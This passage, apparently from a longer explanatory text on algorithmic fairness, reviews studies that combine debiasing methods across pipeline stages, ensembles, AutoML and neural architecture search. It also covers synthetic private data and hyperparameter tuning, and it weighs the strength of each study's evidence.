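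Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, combined methods meant to make models fairer, whereas Simson and colleagues varied ordinary design choices. Two of the nine methods change the training data, four change the training objective and three adjust the model's output. Using one method from each of two or all three stages gives 50 combinations. They tested all 50, along with each method alone and a plain logistic regression, on the Adult, German credit, COMPAS and bank-marketing data.

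Adding a second fix improved fairness somewhat more often than not, though a single fix scored better in 44% of comparisons. Three fixes did no better than two, and their accuracy or F1 was worse in 75% of comparisons. On average, two fixes cut the gap in selection rates from 12 percentage points to five. With three, the share of all people approved rose by seven percentage points, so an employer with a fixed number of jobs couldn't use those models without changes.

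The extra approvals were also less accurate. As the number of fixes rose from zero to three, average F1 fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged group and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged group. On the Adult data, 13 of the pipelines narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed, but only three of them missed fewer high earners in both groups. The other ten missed more in at least one group.

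Some fixes undid others. Ghai and colleagues ranked all 60 pipelines by the gap in true positive rates. One training method ranked second when followed by an equalized odds adjustment, but 51st when followed by a "calibrated" version of that adjustment, which is also meant to keep scores usable as probabilities. The ten worst pipelines on this measure all ended with the calibrated version, and all had a larger gap than the plain logistic regression.

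The study's example of incompatible fixes is less convincing. The pipeline that appeared most often in the top ten across the various measures combined three fixes. Replacing the last one with the ordinary equalized odds adjustment produced the pipeline that appeared most often in the bottom ten. But that pipeline had the smallest gap of all 60 in selection rates and in true positive rates. It did badly on other measures, including accuracy and whether similar people get similar decisions, but a developer who cared most about selection rates might well choose it.

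Ghai and colleagues also point out that combinations fill most of the top-ten places for fairness. They would fill most of them by chance, since 50 of the 60 pipelines (83%) are combinations. In the published top tens for eight fairness measures, combinations fill 69 of the 80 places (86%). The evidence for them is stronger on selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, where they fill all 30. But the researchers used every method at its default settings, and had trouble running one of the data-changing methods on the bank-marketing data, so the averages for many of the leading combinations may be less reliable.

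### Fixes inside ensembles

An ensemble, such as a random forest or gradient-boosted trees, combines the predictions of several models. Averaging over many models tends to make accuracy more stable. In *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles*, Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues tested whether it also makes fairness more stable, using eight fairness methods, four kinds of ensemble and 13 data sets.

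The table shows their results for methods that change how a model trains. Bagging trains each model on a different random sample of the records, boosting trains each model to correct the errors of those before it, and voting combines models of different types. The researchers scaled the results on each data set from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Fairness here is based on AIR, and instability is how much it varies between splits of the data.

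| | Fairness | Instability of fairness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| One fairness-trained model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Fairness-trained models with bagging | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Fairness-trained models with boosting | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Fairness-trained models with voting | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Bagging slightly reduces fairness but makes the result steadier and improves F1. Boosting makes fairness steadier without worsening fairness or F1. Voting does worse than a single fairness-trained model in every comparison, so combining steps helps only if the developer picks the right combination.

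Feffer and colleagues searched for that combination automatically with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose what to try next. The search ran for up to 20 hours on each data set and aimed for a high average of AIR and F1. For seven of the 13 data sets, it selected a single fairness method with no ensemble. Across all 13, the selected method changed the training data in six cases, the training process in five and the output in two.

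The researchers also produced a chart for choosing a pipeline based on just the number of records and the AIR in the raw data. The pipelines it suggested often did about as well as those found by the long search, but the researchers had built the chart from the same 13 data sets. When they rebuilt it without the German credit data, the AIR of the best pipeline it suggested for those data fell by 0.29. A developer with a new data set would be wise to compare the chart's pick with a few alternatives.

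### Letting a program design the whole pipeline

Automated machine learning goes further and has a program build the whole pipeline. In *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, Simões and Correia (2026) used a genetic algorithm that starts with 25 random pipelines, keeps and recombines the better ones, makes random changes, and repeats. Each pipeline specifies which records and features to keep, how to prepare them, which model to train, and what settings to use.

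They ran the search with two different objectives on the Adult data, a credit-card data set and the bank-marketing data. One objective was predictive performance alone. The other was

0.8 × prediction error + 0.2 × unfairness,

where unfairness is the average of three gaps between groups. The groups combine several attributes, such as age, race and sex.

The researchers report that the fairness objective improved fairness by 14.5% and lowered performance by 9.4% on average. The plain averages of the changes they list are less favorable, with a 10.5% improvement in fairness and an 11.5% drop in performance. The results also differed greatly between data sets.

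| Data | Gap in selection rates | True positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4% smaller | 64% to 61% | 0.92 to 0.91 |
| Credit card | 30% smaller | 37% to 26% | 0.77 to 0.72 |
| Bank marketing | 29% smaller | 48% to 39% | 0.93 to 0.90 |

On the credit-card data, the gap in selection rates fell by about 30%, and so did the true positive rate. Part of the reduction in the gap may come from making fewer positive predictions, since a model that selects almost nobody can't have a large gap. Simões and Correia had included the true positive rate in the objective to discourage this, but they apparently gave it too little weight.

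The fairness objective also led the program to use 36% less data and to choose simpler models, such as logistic regression, more often. The researchers suggest that dropping records helped to balance the data, but that seems doubtful because the smallest groups' share of the records barely changed.

Both versions of the search covered the whole pipeline, so the experiment measures the effect of adding fairness to the objective. To measure the benefit of searching several steps together, the researchers would have needed a third version with the same objective and 30 minutes of search time that could change only one step.

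### Searching for a better network design

A search can also change the structure of a neural network, such as the number of layers and the number of units in each. Researchers call this neural architecture search (NAS). Dooley and others had used it to find fairer face-recognition models, and *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS* (Das and Dooley, 2023) applied it to tables of data about people.

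Das and Dooley first trained 100 random configurations of each of three network types on the Adult data, COMPAS and a census data set for Pennsylvania. On each data set, some choices of settings changed the gap in selection rates by up to 40 percentage points. They dropped one type, a basic network, because many of its configurations learned to predict the more common outcome for everybody.

For the other two types, they searched the design and the training settings together, optimizing for both accuracy and fairness. To save time, the program trained many candidates briefly, then trained the most promising third for longer, up to ten passes through the data. When the search optimized only for accuracy, the resulting models were sometimes slightly more accurate but much less fair.

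Compared with 12 existing fairness methods, the search usually found networks that were fairer, more accurate or both. It also worked when combined with one of them, which edits the features to make them less informative about the protected attribute. That method had made the census models less accurate, and the search recovered some of the lost accuracy.

However, the comparison was uneven because Das and Dooley tuned their own networks extensively but ran many of the competing methods at default settings, some of them on simpler models. The results show that network design affects fairness, but not that developers should spend a given amount of computing time on it rather than on tuning an existing method.

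### Does the best step depend on the data?

Feffer and colleagues' program chose different steps for different data sets. The benchmark in *Where to Intervene?* tests this on artificial data. Some organisations that can't share real records for privacy reasons generate artificial ones with similar statistics and add random noise. Under differential privacy, changing one real person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. When ε is 0.05, that is a change of about 5%, which is strong protection, but when ε is 20 there is little protection. The noise usually makes models less accurate and can widen the gaps between groups.

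The researchers trained models on such data at 12 levels of privacy, using Adult, COMPAS, census data from Utah and an invented data set. They tested eight fairness methods and scored each model by

√(½ × (1 − performance)² + ½ × gap²),

where performance is accuracy or F1, the gap is in selection rates or true positive rates, and lower scores are better. Adjusting the output had a better score than changing the training data in 72.8% of comparisons, and a better score than changing the training objective in 79.2%. The average differences were 0.020 and 0.029. For comparison, completely closing a gap of ten percentage points in a model with 80% accuracy improves its score by 0.017, so these differences are not trivial.

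Adjusting the output might have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers set the adjustments using real records that the other methods didn't get. The ranking stayed the same when they set the adjustments using private artificial records instead, and it held for all three types of model they tested.

The ranking depended more on the measure than on the data set. Across all methods, the fixes narrowed the gap in true positive rates by 12 points and the gap in selection rates by nine, but widened the gap in accuracy by two. With one of the two generators of artificial data, models performed well below models trained on real data even when the privacy protection was weak, and no later fix could make up for the difference.

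Why, then, did Feffer and colleagues' program choose to adjust the output for only two of 13 data sets? Probably because the only output adjustment available to it was calibrated equalized odds, the method that did so badly in Ghai and colleagues' rankings. In *Where to Intervene?*, it was also the least reliable of the three output adjustments. The other two were ordinary equalized odds and a method that changes borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. A step of the pipeline can look good or bad depending on which method represents it. (All three adjustments use each person's group to make decisions, so a lender would face the same legal problem as with separate thresholds.)

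### How much of a method's advantage is tuning

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection to such rankings. An earlier benchmark had compared seven training methods under a single combination of settings and ranked HSIC best overall. HSIC penalises any statistical dependence between a model's output and the protected attribute. Ganesh and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven combinations of network size, learning rate (how far each training step moves the model) and batch size (how many records each step uses).

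The best method depended on the settings. On the Adult data, two other methods matched or beat HSIC at some settings. Most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly with large batches and a high learning rate, which suit a developer who needs quick results. Adversarial debiasing and a related method did well at those settings, though both were unremarkable elsewhere. HSIC also lost its lead on the two smallest data sets, probably because it compares the records within a batch, and small data sets use small batches.

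When the researchers compared only the best models from each method, several methods were about equally good on almost every data set, and all seven were on the German credit data. A developer can then choose between methods on other grounds, such as training time. On one large census data set, some methods took about ten minutes to train and others seven.

These methods also differ in how arbitrary their decisions are. Ganesh and colleagues measured the share of people whose prediction changed between versions of a model with similar accuracy. On the Adult data, it was 17% without a fairness method, 28% with HSIC and 47% with adversarial debiasing. This is a reason to be cautious about adversarial debiasing, the method Upstart favoured, even where it narrows the gap between groups as well as the alternatives do.

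The experiment shows that a comparison between steps means little if the researchers tuned one method and left the others at their defaults. It doesn't show that the steps are interchangeable, because all seven methods change the training step. Uneven tuning weakens the evidence from Das and Dooley's result, Ghai and colleagues' rankings, and FinRegLab's poor result for reweighting. *Where to Intervene?* holds up better, because its researchers also tried tuning the training methods and found that adjusting the output still did better overall. Cruz and Hardt's comparison is stronger still, because it included 50 versions of every combination.

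Tuning can't correct a bad target such as the hospital's, though, or supply information missing from the records. The objection therefore applies mainly to methods that keep the same target and records.

### Choosing where to look

None of the searches in this section changed the prediction target or collected new data. Simões and Correia's program could discard records and features but not collect new ones. Black, Naidu and colleagues found a similar concentration on modelling in their survey.

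A developer could add the missing steps to a search. Three candidate targets and two sources of data would multiply Simson and colleagues' 61,440 combinations by six, so a 1% sample would mean training about 3,700 models. That is practical for a small model, leaving aside the cost of the data.

Comparing the results is harder because a search program ranks models by how well they predict a label, and models with different targets have different labels. A program can't choose between the hospital's cost and chronic-conditions models, for example, until someone has said what the hospital is trying to achieve. Someone also has to choose the fairness measure, since the same pipeline in Ghai and colleagues' experiment ranked first on one measure and near last on another.

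Developers therefore need some idea of where a disparity comes from before they start a search. The classroom exercise by Black, Naidu and colleagues suggests that even people trained in machine learning find the source hard to identify. Developers can narrow the possibilities by testing the target against other measures of the real goal and by plotting a learning curve for each group. Both checks, described in earlier sections, take little work. If the target passes and the curves have flattened, a bank that searches only the tuning settings of its current model will probably waste its time.
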